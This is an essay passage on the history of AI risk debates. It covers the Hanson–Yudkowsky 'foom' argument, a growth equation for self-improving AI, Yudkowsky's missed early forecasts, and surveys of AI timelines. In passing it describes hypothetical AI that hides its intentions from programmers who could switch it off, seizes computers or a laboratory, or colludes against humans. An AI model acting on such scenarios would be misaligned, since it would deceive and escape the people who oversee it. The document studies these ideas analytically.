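This is a serious objection to relying on tests alone, but it applies only to failures that require abilities the tested machine lacks. Many others would show up earlier. The smile machine, for example, would probably not go from making no faces to making a million overnight. Some earlier version would be able to make 150 a day, would prefer that to helping, and would start doing it in front of programmers who could still switch it off. A machine that hid its intentions might prevent this warning, but the first machines to try would presumably hide them badly.

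The builders' method therefore needs intermediate machines, and enough time to learn from them. Hibbard (2003), in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes a 2003 message in which Goertzel recognized this. Goertzel wrote that peer review and government regulation might help in a soft takeoff, but that much of what the institute was saying made more sense for a hard one. He forecast a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, because difficult technical problems would remain and because a machine, like a person, would need long experience to use its intelligence well. Decades would give researchers time to build, test and correct many generations of machines, but they might not finish testing even the first in the takeoff of weeks or hours that Yudkowsky was planning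 for.

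## Robin Hanson: why he expected gradual change across the economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about whether researchers would have years to test weak machines before strong ones arrived. Hanson, a former AI researcher, thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. But he objected to one part of Yudkowsky's account, in which a single machine goes from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance of that below 1 per cent, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

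Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008, and then in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the live debate. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for the sudden leap in AI capability.

### Jumps in growth and thousands of small insights

Hanson started from the history of economic growth, which he read as very long periods of fairly steady growth, each followed by a jump to a much faster rate. He counted three such jumps: the arrival of the first humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Based on their timing, he thought another was likely within a century. The transition would take a few years at most, and the world economy would then double every week to every month.

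An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after a year, so Hanson's future was gradual only by comparison with Yudkowsky's. The more important difference was that Hanson expected the growth to be spread across the economy. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely, because the rivals could neither copy them nor trade with them. Farming spread about half by farmers taking land and half by their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained somewhat from industrialising early but did not take over the world, because it needed suppliers and customers elsewhere and other places could copy it. Hanson thought information now leaked more easily than ever, so whoever had the first advanced AI would probably get only a modest lead.

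He also thought that progress comes mostly from many small improvements. He asked readers to imagine a firm called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps them secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

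Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not made his team much better at inventing tools, so there was never a strong feedback loop. That distinction is fair, but people at the time could easily have expected one, which was part of Hanson's point.

Hanson separated a mind's "architecture", its basic design, from its "content", the many smaller things it has learned or inherited, and he thought content mattered more. He compared a mind to New York, which works well because a huge number of details fit together. People would not abandon it for a new city in the desert with a better street plan. He admired Cyc, Lenat's hand-entered store of common sense. He thought that expecting human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design was "pure fantasy". If AI improved mainly by accumulating content, and firms shared standards and content as software companies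 do, the whole industry could grow very fast without one project leaving the others behind.

Hanson thought researchers would probably scan human brains and run copies of them as software before anyone built this kind of AI. He expected these copies in two to six decades.

### A brain in a box in a basement

Yudkowsky imagined a team much like the small AGI projects he already knew. Working in a basement, its members would combine a few deep insights of their own with published work to build a machine intelligent enough to reprogram itself. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe this scenario. He expected the leap in intelligence to take weeks or hours, though he wrote that his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson pointed out that two years might give the world time to notice the machine and destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that people had kept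 secrets for that long before.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a similar overall layout, yet four chimpanzees cannot do one person's work. Evolution produced this difference in only about five million years, without making the brain a thousand times larger. Yudkowsky concluded that better brain designs had not become steadily harder to find as intelligence rose to the human level. He saw no reason for them to become harder to find just above that level, since human thinking has many visible flaws that a designer could correct.

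Hanson found this unconvincing. He said a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns, and that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't teach anyone to build a car. Yudkowsky himself said the comparison only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because five million years leaves room for many separate changes.

Language makes the chimpanzee comparison harder to interpret. If the important change was that humans could pass on what they learned, then a fairly small difference in design had enormous consequences, as Yudkowsky thought. But most of those consequences came through knowledge that people accumulated and shared over tens of thousands of years, as Hanson would expect. Neither a chimpanzee raised today nor a human raised alone in a forest could build a computer.

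In 2011 Yudkowsky also argued from genetics that the brain's design could not be very complicated, because the human genome would fit into about 750 megabytes and he thought at least 90 per cent of it was junk. He guessed that researchers were missing about ten major insights, and probably not a hundred. But something with a simple design may still have to learn a great deal before it is useful. Hanson had made a similar point in 2008, when he said that parents direct a baby's attention and tell it a great deal.

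Another reason Yudkowsky expected one machine to pull ahead was that AI programs in 2008 shared almost nothing they had learned. A programmer could download a database of chess games but not another program's understanding of chess. Two programs with different designs would store even the idea of an apple in incompatible ways, so neither could use the other's improvements. Hanson thought this was true of systems built by academics and visionaries, who had little reason to make them compatible, but he expected commercial developers to behave differently.

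Yudkowsky also denied that sharing would make people safe. If many AIs improved together, human brains would stay at their old speed and nobody could upgrade them, so the AIs might agree to dispose of people who contributed nothing. Hanson answered that AIs would depend on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, so they would not want to endanger these institutions by exterminating humans. Most economists would recognise this reasoning, but it assumes that AIs could not easily write rules that protect each other and leave people out. If they could, people might be in danger even if AI developed as Hanson expected.

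### An equation for the disagreement

They also disagreed about what happens once a machine's improvements help it make further improvements. Yudkowsky explained his view with a bond that pays interest. An investor who spends the interest every year collects the same amount each time, while one who buys more bonds with it gets exponential growth. He expected a similar change in the shape of the curve when AI began doing AI research. A simple equation, which neither of them used in this form, makes the question exact:

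dI/dt = cI^k

Here *I* is the machine's capability and dI/dt is how fast it is growing. The constant *c* sets the basic pace, and *k* measures how strongly present capability speeds up further growth. If *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1 a year, capability develops like this:

| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
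| k = 1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| k = 2 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.00 | no finite value |

When *k* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When it is exactly 1, doublings always take the same time, and when it is above 1 they get shorter. For *k* = 2 the solution is 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), which reaches infinity at ten years. A real machine would first run into physical limits or run out of something it needs, but it could improve enormously before then.

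One of Yudkowsky's examples is a case of *k* = 2. In it, the speed of computer chips doubles with every eighteen months of researchers' work, and the researchers are programs running on the latest chips. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months, the third takes four and a half, and the infinite series of doublings ends after three years. Chip speed would grow exponentially even if the researchers' speed stayed constant, and their increasing speed multiplies that growth rate. Yudkowsky said the example was not remotely realistic and used it to show how much difference this feedback loop makes.

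The value of *k* also affects whether one project can pull far ahead of the others. If two projects learn nothing from each other and one starts with a 10 per cent lead, that lead shrinks to under 7 per cent after ten years with *k* = 0.5 and stays at 10 per cent with *k* = 1. With *k* = 2, the leader reaches infinity after about nine years, when its rival is only at 11. Copying would narrow the gap, which is why Hanson put so much weight on leaks and shared standards.

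Hanson's forecast amounts to exponential growth with a sudden rise in the growth rate. He pointed out that economies are full of loops in which one kind of growth helps another. Better transport, for example, makes larger markets possible, and these support more specialised work on transport. Yet the economy as a whole usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. If the doubling time falls from sixteen years, roughly what it was in 2008, to one month, the continuous growth rate rises from about 0.04 to 8.3 a year.

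Yudkowsky thought a self-improving machine would be very unlikely to grow at a pace people found comfortable. He expected it to either stop improving or race away, which he called "flatline or FOOM". He gave two real examples of stopping. A compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, can speed itself up once but gains nothing from a second try. Lenat's program Eurisko rewrote some of its own rules of thumb, improved a little and then ran out of useful changes. Hanson compared the prediction of runaway growth to a business plan that predicts explosive sales. Half of a company's mathematical models may show it becoming fabulously rich, but this doesn't give it a 50 per cent chance of doing so.

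### Why nobody could measure k in 2008

Neither man had a machine to measure, so every growth record they could use came from evolution or from people whose brains stayed much the same. The question was what would happen once the researchers themselves improved. Hanson was predicting the next growth jump from three or four earlier ones, and he gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue as before.

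Hanson and Yudkowsky also never agreed on a unit of intelligence, and the value of *k* depends on the unit. A chess program needs many times more computing power for each equal step up in its rating. If its computing power grows exponentially, its rating rises in a straight line, so *k* is 1 in units of computing power but 0 in rating points. Hanson suggested measuring intelligence by something like economic output, while Yudkowsky usually spoke of the ability to hit small targets among many possibilities.

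Even with a machine and a scale, early measurements might not have helped, because the three curves in the table are within 1 per cent of each other after one year.

Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on his forecast. He argued that progress would include sudden insights, bottlenecks and windfalls, such as a machine taking over badly protected computers on the internet, and that self-improvement would magnify every irregularity. Hanson once asked him whether his theory fitted past growth rates, and the question surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought to check. Hanson preferred ideas that many researchers had tested on familiar problems, and distrusted new ones invented for the distant future. Yudkowsky thought Hanson applied this standard unevenly, because Hanson's own economic model assumed that machine workers would become cheaper over time but never faster than people, and no economist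 had tested that assumption on a real case.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed even about existing technology. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, chips would double in speed every nineteen months instead of every eighteen. Hanson replied that Jed Harris, an expert on chips, seemed to disagree.

### How their predictions have fared

The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 looked a little like a basement project, since three people trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. But they depended on 1.2 million labelled photographs that other people had collected. Within a year most of the leading entrants were using the same kind of network, which fits Hanson's idea that a leader's advantage shrinks as others adopt its methods.

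Computing power and data became far more important after that. By 2024 a single company's training centre could hold 100,000 specialised chips. In 2008 Yudkowsky had suspected that a desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a person's. He was guessing at what a good enough designer could do, so the data centres don't prove him wrong, but nobody has found such a design. He had also listed five ways people convince themselves they can build AI without understanding intelligence. The first, buying a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and running the best neural networks on it, is the closest of the five to what companies later did. He granted that two of the others, copying the brain and simulating evolution, would work eventually, but he did not say this of the first.

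Hanson was right that a capable machine needs a vast amount of content, but wrong about how the machine would get it. Language models learn from raw text using a fairly simple general design, which is much closer to what he called fantasy than to Cyc. He was more accurate in a comment under the same post, where he wrote that builders would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", as they now do by training models on a large part of the internet.

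Yudkowsky's best prediction was that advanced AI would be general. He did not believe that an AI could match people at something like biological research without being able to learn many other jobs, and he compared such an AI to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. By contrast, he understood Hanson to be forecasting a world of specialised AIs that could do everything a person does only when combined, though he warned that he might be misrepresenting Hanson's view. Since the early 2020s, a single trained model has been able to translate, write programs, answer legal questions and discuss photographs. The same basic method is also used for speech, images and the control of robots.

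Hanson did better on sharing. Developers now routinely download a network that somebody else has trained and adapt it to their own purpose, so they do get learned content from others. Rival companies use similar designs and hire each other's staff, and no project has yet left all the others far behind.

Yudkowsky had also described in advance an outcome that would count against him "to some degree". In it, programmers improve a machine fairly smoothly up to average human ability, and the machine performs many tasks very well but cannot redesign itself. He considered this possible but unlikely. Progress up to the mid-2020s looked a lot like this, with researchers doing nearly all the improving.

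The change Hanson expected also resembled the gradual path that Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Garfinkel described AI systems taking over more tasks each year while individual systems slowly become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it already outperforms people at most things, and many other powerful systems exist. If AI developed this way, Garfinkel expected people to see small failures before disastrous ones.

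### Two opposite verdicts

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, judged that progress in AI had fitted Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. He counted the central role of computing power and data as a point in Hanson's favour, though he acknowledged that Hanson had not foreseen anything like deep learning. He faulted Yudkowsky for having been confident of a sudden, local leap that needed little computing power, and thought Yudkowsky's reasons, including those about chimpanzees and the small genome, were much too weak for so extreme a forecast.

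Garfinkel said that he had picked out bad predictions and that a full survey would be kinder to Yudkowsky. He was also harsh in attributing to Yudkowsky the suggestion that economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson proposed that figure as a summary of what Yudkowsky's scenario required. Yudkowsky replied that it didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the machine had advanced nanotechnology. He expected some years of work before the critical point, which made his forecast less absurd, though still extraordinary.

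Yudkowsky had already given the opposite verdict in 2021, when he claimed to have come off better than Hanson in an exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress. Yudkowsky counted his early recognition of AGI's importance as a success, and thought that people with Hanson's outlook had been surprised by AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero. AlphaZero is the stronger example because a single design learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone, without any human games, so a good architecture did beat accumulated human content. But it learned by playing millions of games against itself on thousands of specialised chips, and few real-world problems have exact rules that let a machine practise so easily.

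The verdicts differ largely because Garfinkel looked at what AI needed in order to improve, while Yudkowsky looked at whether it could suddenly do things that cautious people had not expected. Christiano offered to bet on measurable trends such as spending and revenue instead, and another participant objected that nobody could score such loose claims afterwards. Garfinkel has the better case on what AI systems are made of and who builds them. Yudkowsky's prediction about how general a single system would become was closer, and Garfinkel does not credit him for it in his assessment of the debate.

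### AI working on AI

There was little evidence about *k* when either verdict was written, because AI still contributed little to AI research. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini language models to propose changes to programs and then tests them. It made one operation used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini was therefore helping to speed up its own training, but this feedback loop was about as weak as the one Yudkowsky had seen at Intel.

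Even people who used AI tools found it hard to judge how the tools affected their work. In the first half of 2025 the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, yet afterwards believed they had been about 20 per cent faster. Those tools were soon out of date. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of the research, so the loop that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about in the abstract, in which AI helps to improve AI, was now part of how companies worked.

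AI can do a large share of the work on a project without speeding up the whole project by as much. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55 days. Hanson was thinking of this sort of delay when he said that a feedback loop must be much stronger than the effects that hold it back. The delay shrinks if AI also chooses better experiments, so that researchers need fewer of them, or finds ways to run them on less hardware.

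Faster progress alone would not show that *k* is above 1 either, because companies have also been spending far more on chips and staff. Doubling times would have to get shorter while those resources stayed the same. Yudkowsky made one clearly testable claim in 2008, when he wrote that programmers should not be able to push a machine past the level of a very smart human and see it go on improving smoothly, with no explosion. In late 2026 the best systems surpass nearly everyone at some intellectual work but fall short of ordinary professionals at other work, and people still direct the research that improves them.

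## Did slow progress show that advanced AI was far off?

Researchers in the 2000s often said they weren't worried because AI's slow progress suggested that human-level AI was very far off. The Friendly AI writers' predictions appeared to confirm this, because some very early dates that Yudkowsky had given passed without event.

### The dates Yudkowsky gave

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for finishing a self-improving AI, and said 2005 would be better. He called the target "not the most likely date". He chose it as a deadline because he expected somebody to develop nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, and use it in a war that might kill everyone. He wanted a superintelligence to exist first.

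In an appendix, he estimated that if work continued at its current pace and nobody intervened, AI would arrive in 2020 and the copying of human brains into computers in 2040. He had given nanotechnology about an even chance of arriving by 2012, but moved this to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He therefore planned to bring AI forward by ten to fifteen years, which he thought plausible because AI research was comparatively easy to speed up with money.

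Yudkowsky (1999), in *The next 100 months*, had already given a "hoped-for timeline" for this. Nothing much happens until 2007. On 8 January 2008, the institute borrows the world's spare computing power for a day and starts its program. By nine in the morning the program is rewriting itself wholesale, by ten it controls a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, and at two in the afternoon the Singularity occurs, with "No time to panic." It would be unfair to judge a hoped-for timeline as a forecast, but he evidently thought something like it could happen within nine years.

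Yudkowsky also made real forecasts. In 2001 he expected the institute's final AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", in a passage Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. In an essay he last revised at about the age of twenty, which Garfinkel also quotes, Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made the idea famous, was then estimating roughly 2013. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a later account, Yudkowsky in 1999 expected a nanotechnological catastrophe between 2003 and 2015 and put the chance of human extinction from it at 70 per cent or more.

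He had started with a later date. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a calculation from his 1996 manifesto that put the Singularity in 2021, based on the growth of computing power and the assumption that faster computers would help to design still faster ones. Within five years, his expected date had become more than a decade earlier. One reason was his growing confidence in his own designs. In a note added to the plan after founding the institute, he wrote that he now understood seed AI better and that a private research team might build it with fewer resources than he had thought.

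Yudkowsky's forecasts clearly failed, but the other well-known early writers gave later dates or wider ranges, none of which had passed by the end of 2026. Bostrom argued in 1997 that superintelligence was plausible in the first third of the twenty-first century, and added in 2008 that he didn't think the probability was more than half. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to that range in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk at an AI conference in July 2010.

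### What the missed dates count against

Garfinkel wrote his essay after Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. He wanted to stop readers from accepting that estimate on Yudkowsky's authority, and the missed dates were his clearest evidence. Yudkowsky had been confident before that a new technology would soon destroy humanity, and he had been wrong. He had also been confident that his small team could build AGI. In its documentation for Flare, a programming language it later cancelled, the institute promised to solve problems that programmers could not realistically solve in any other language. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident in dramatic views and to overrate his own insights into AI.

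One defence is that a target is different from a forecast. Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere that he did not "project" a date for the Singularity, and that he would have a reasonable chance of reaching it in 2005 if somebody gave him a hundred million dollars a year. In an email that the reporter published as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh and Yudkowsky, 2001), he said he was "not necessarily doing this because I forecast a large probability of success". He had picked the actions with the best chance of success, even if that chance was small. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the 2010 target as a prediction. It doesn't defend the 2001 guess, which included the word "probably", or his expectations for nanotechnology. The target also made sense only if nanotechnology was coming as soon as he thought, and it still had not arrived by 2026.

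Yudkowsky has also disowned this work, telling readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He first published his views as a teenager, so it is fair that he shouldn't have to defend them today, but leaving out the early years would improve any forecaster's record. Garfinkel thinks twenty is not that young, and he found signs of the same confidence later. By 2005 at the latest, Yudkowsky was writing that his theory of AI at the time might let a project succeed with only a few programmers, provided they were brilliant.

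When Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* and elsewhere, he mostly regretted missing the danger of his own project. Garfinkel could not find anywhere that Yudkowsky had publicly taken into account the predicted dates that had proved wrong, and trusted Yudkowsky's current judgement less because of it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in the comments that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who makes bold claims in a new field. He thought that people with cleaner records had often just never made a large claim, and that Yudkowsky's chief contribution was to notice which questions mattered. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but denied that this made his probabilities more reliable. Both points seem right, since a person can be the first to see a problem and still be bad at guessing when it will arrive.

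Yudkowsky's case for starting early did not depend on his dates. He told McCullagh in 2001 that if AI took another fifty years, "we have 50 years to plan in advance about friendly AI". The near date clearly mattered to him personally, since he was living as though AI might come tomorrow and gave that as his reason for skipping formal education. But a reader who thought 2010 absurd could still accept the remark about planning.

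The missed dates are good evidence that Yudkowsky was overconfident, especially about his own designs, but much weaker evidence about when AI would come. The lack of a superintelligence by the end of 2010 ruled out that date, but it was no reason to prefer 2150 to 2035. Predictions that AI would come soon did make the subject harder to take seriously. In October 2000, Andrew Lias complained on the Extropians list that believers in human-level AI had embarrassed themselves so often with overconfident estimates that outsiders thought the whole venture a joke, "regardless of the merits of any particular line of research".

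### Sixty years of forecasts

Yudkowsky's failed predictions were a small part of a much longer record of AI forecasts. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the main attempt to study that record. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers for the Singularity Institute, searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year with a 50 per cent chance if there was one.

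Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast, given by 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts, put AI 16 to 25 years away. A forecaster who chooses such a date can claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They found no support for it, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

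Experts usually judge well when they do the same task repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. People who forecast human-level AI get no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", meaning steady work whose length a manager can estimate, from insight. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. They doubted that anyone could say when mathematicians would solve it, and suggested that its age was a hint that a solution was probably not near. In November 2026, fourteen years after their paper, a proof made with AI settled it. Once people had new tools for working on the problem, its age was a poor guide to how soon it would be solved.

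The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, came from a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each forecaster had reached the prediction, and they acknowledged the error. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, it found that AGI researchers and futurists expected human-level AI considerably sooner than other AI researchers did.

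The claim that AI is always about twenty years away also needs qualifying, since almost two thirds of the 95 forecasts fell outside the 16-to-25-year range. Armstrong and Sotala were struck that the fifteen forecasts that had already failed looked much like the rest, but only forecasts that named a date before 2012 could have failed by then. A 1970 forecast that AI would take a hundred years could not be among the failures, even if it later proves wrong.

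Forecasters disagree widely even after these corrections. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) still found no sign that the predicted dates were converging. This is an equally good reason to distrust anyone who was sure AI would arrive in 2010 and anyone who was sure it was centuries away.

Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources to see how often the field had promised human-level AI. He had left the Singularity Institute by then and was advising a philanthropic foundation on AI. He had often heard that people should discount AI researchers' latest forecasts because researchers repeatedly overpromise. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the famous examples came from a fairly small number of people. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in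 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Some of the famous predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but he did so in a passage about which jobs people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Minsky denied making the three-to-eight-year forecast that *Life* magazine printed in 1970, and later said the reporter had made it up. The same article gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and credited the robot it covered with abilities it did not have.

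After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems. The institute's search found only three published forecasts by individuals from between 1971 and 1992, all based on the growth of computing power. The field had therefore made one large, memorable mistake about human-level AI and then become cautious. That single episode is weak evidence for a general rule that AI always takes longer than people expect.

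Muehlhauser also thought the collection was too narrow to support strong conclusions. About 70 per cent of the individual forecasts he examined came from the earliest AI scientists, from futurists who knew each other through lists such as SL4, or from Kruel's interviews. The people who compiled the collection worked with the institute, and a search by people with friends in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

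### What researchers expected

Surveys avoid part of this problem, because people who would never publish a predicted date may still answer a questionnaire. But the results depended heavily on whom the organisers asked and what they asked about.

Muehlhauser describes the earliest known survey, taken in 1972 among 67 British and American computer scientists. More than half expected computers with adult human intelligence by 2022, and 42 per cent thought it would take longer. The 42 per cent were right, and they were a large minority even at the end of the period of greatest hype.

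In July 2006 researchers met at Dartmouth College for AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the workshop that founded the field. In an informal poll there, reported by AI Impacts, 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years for AI to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would never happen. This is the best evidence that people who knew the field in the 2000s thought the Friendly AI writers' subject was remote. But simulating "every aspect" is a very demanding standard. Someone could expect machines to do all of a scientist's work by 2040 and still answer "never" because they thought machines would not simulate grief or a sense of humour.

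Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the 2009 conference on AGI. The median respondent gave an even chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be mistaken for a person. The respondents were attending a conference about building AGI, so they were unlikely to think it impossible.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the largest survey of the period in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming no great disruption to science. They wrote to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied.

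| Year | Who answered | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Adult human intelligence | 27% within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50, 42% later |
| 2005 | 26 technology experts | Functional copy of a human brain | Median 2085 |
| 2006 | Participants at AI@50 | Every aspect of human intelligence | 41% in more than 50 years, 41% never |
| 2009 | 21 participants at an AGI conference | Passing the Turing test | Even chance by 2040 |
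| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Most human professions | Even chance by 2040 |

The most-cited authors matter most here, because nobody can dismiss them as AGI enthusiasts. Their median estimates gave a 10 per cent chance of such machines by 2024 and an even chance by 2050. Only 29 of the hundred replied, and those who thought the question silly presumably discarded the email, as some of Kruel's experts nearly did. Even so, the respondents saw a real chance of such machines within about a decade, which is far from the view that the subject had nothing to do with anyone then working.

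Between the 2006 and 2009 conferences, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that people might build superintelligent machines within a century. He thought this less likely than Kurzweil's readers supposed, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty, disease and climate change in the meantime. Many of his colleagues would probably have agreed.

### How much an empty decade should change a forecast

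The argument from slow progress combines two pieces of evidence, that human-level AI had not arrived by 2010 and that existing AI was not visibly close to it. A simple calculation shows how much each should have changed a reasonable person's view.

Suppose that at the start of 2001 someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that human-level AI will arrive between 2001 and 2010, a 40 per cent chance that it will arrive between 2011 and 2040, and a 40 per cent chance that it will arrive later or never. If it has not arrived by the end of 2010, the first possibility is ruled out. The other two remain equally likely, so each now has a probability of 50 per cent. The chance that AI will arrive between 2011 and 2040 has risen from 40 to 50 per cent, though the chance of having it by 2040 has fallen from 60 to 50 per cent.

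The person also notices that progress has been slow. This matters only if slow progress was more likely under one outcome than the other. Suppose the chance of such a slow decade was 30 per cent if AI was going to arrive by 2040, and 60 per cent if it was not. Multiplying each by its starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for arrival by 2040 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for later or never. The ratio is one to two, so the probabilities become 33 and 67 per cent.

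The result depends on that ratio:

| How many times likelier a slow decade is if AI comes late or never | Chance of arrival in 2011–2040 | Chance of later or never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |

To become 90 per cent sure that AI would not come by 2040, this person would have to think a slow decade nine times as likely if AI does not arrive by 2040 as if it does. A researcher could have started out more doubtful, but then most of the confidence would come from the starting assumptions rather than from the slow decade.

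The same arithmetic explains why Garfinkel was right to count the missed dates against the forecaster. Suppose one person had given a 70 per cent chance of AI by 2010 and another had given 20 per cent. AI did not arrive by then, an outcome to which the first person had given a 30 per cent chance and the second 80 per cent. That is a reason to trust the second person's judgement more, by a factor of 8 to 3. These figures are invented, since Yudkowsky gave no such percentage, but a similar calculation would count against anyone who had been confident of AI by 2008 or 2010.

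### What kind of progress was slow

The disagreement therefore depends on how different the years from 2001 to 2010 should have looked if human-level AI was about thirty years away. The sceptics sensibly argued that an intelligent machine would need vision, language, common sense and much else, and that engineers would have to solve these one at a time. If human-level AI was thirty years off, some of these parts should already have worked well, yet Cyc, for one, still could not learn on its own. On this view, a ratio of four or more is quite reasonable.

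As early as 1961, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told a panel that computers were bad at recognising patterns and at judgement, and that good machines for such work might need to be organised quite differently. Muehlhauser quotes him as expecting that no single component of such a machine would have a simple job that anyone could describe. This description fits a large neural network well. If AI was going to come from machines like that, slow progress with hand-written rules was mainly evidence about the limits of that approach, rather than about how far off advanced AI was.

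The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. AI researchers largely ignored or misrepresented him. Muehlhauser expected the criticism to be poor but was impressed, because Dreyfus had been largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that things were impossible for a "digital computer", when he had shown at most that they were impossible for one programmed with the methods of the time. Researchers who concluded from the disappointing programs of 2005 that AI was far off also confused the limits of existing methods with the limits of computers.

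Meanwhile, computing power was getting cheaper every year, and people were filling the internet with text and photographs. Neither looked like progress in AI at the time, but the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 needed both. A neural network trained with too little data and computation performs badly, and its performance is a poor guide to how well a much larger one will do. If AI was going to develop this way, the world in 2005 could have looked almost the same whether or not human-level AI would exist in 2035, and the ratio in the table should have been close to one.

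Nobody in 2005 could be sure which picture was right, and growth in computing power was not a reliable guide either. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used it to predict human-level AI for about 2010, but the prediction failed. In Yudkowsky's later dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary version of himself objects to Moravec's forecast and to later ones of the same kind, though Yudkowsky had made a similar calculation in 1996. A fair-minded person in 2010 might have chosen a ratio of about two and put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at about one in three. Slow progress was a reason to lower one's estimate, but not to treat the matter as settled.

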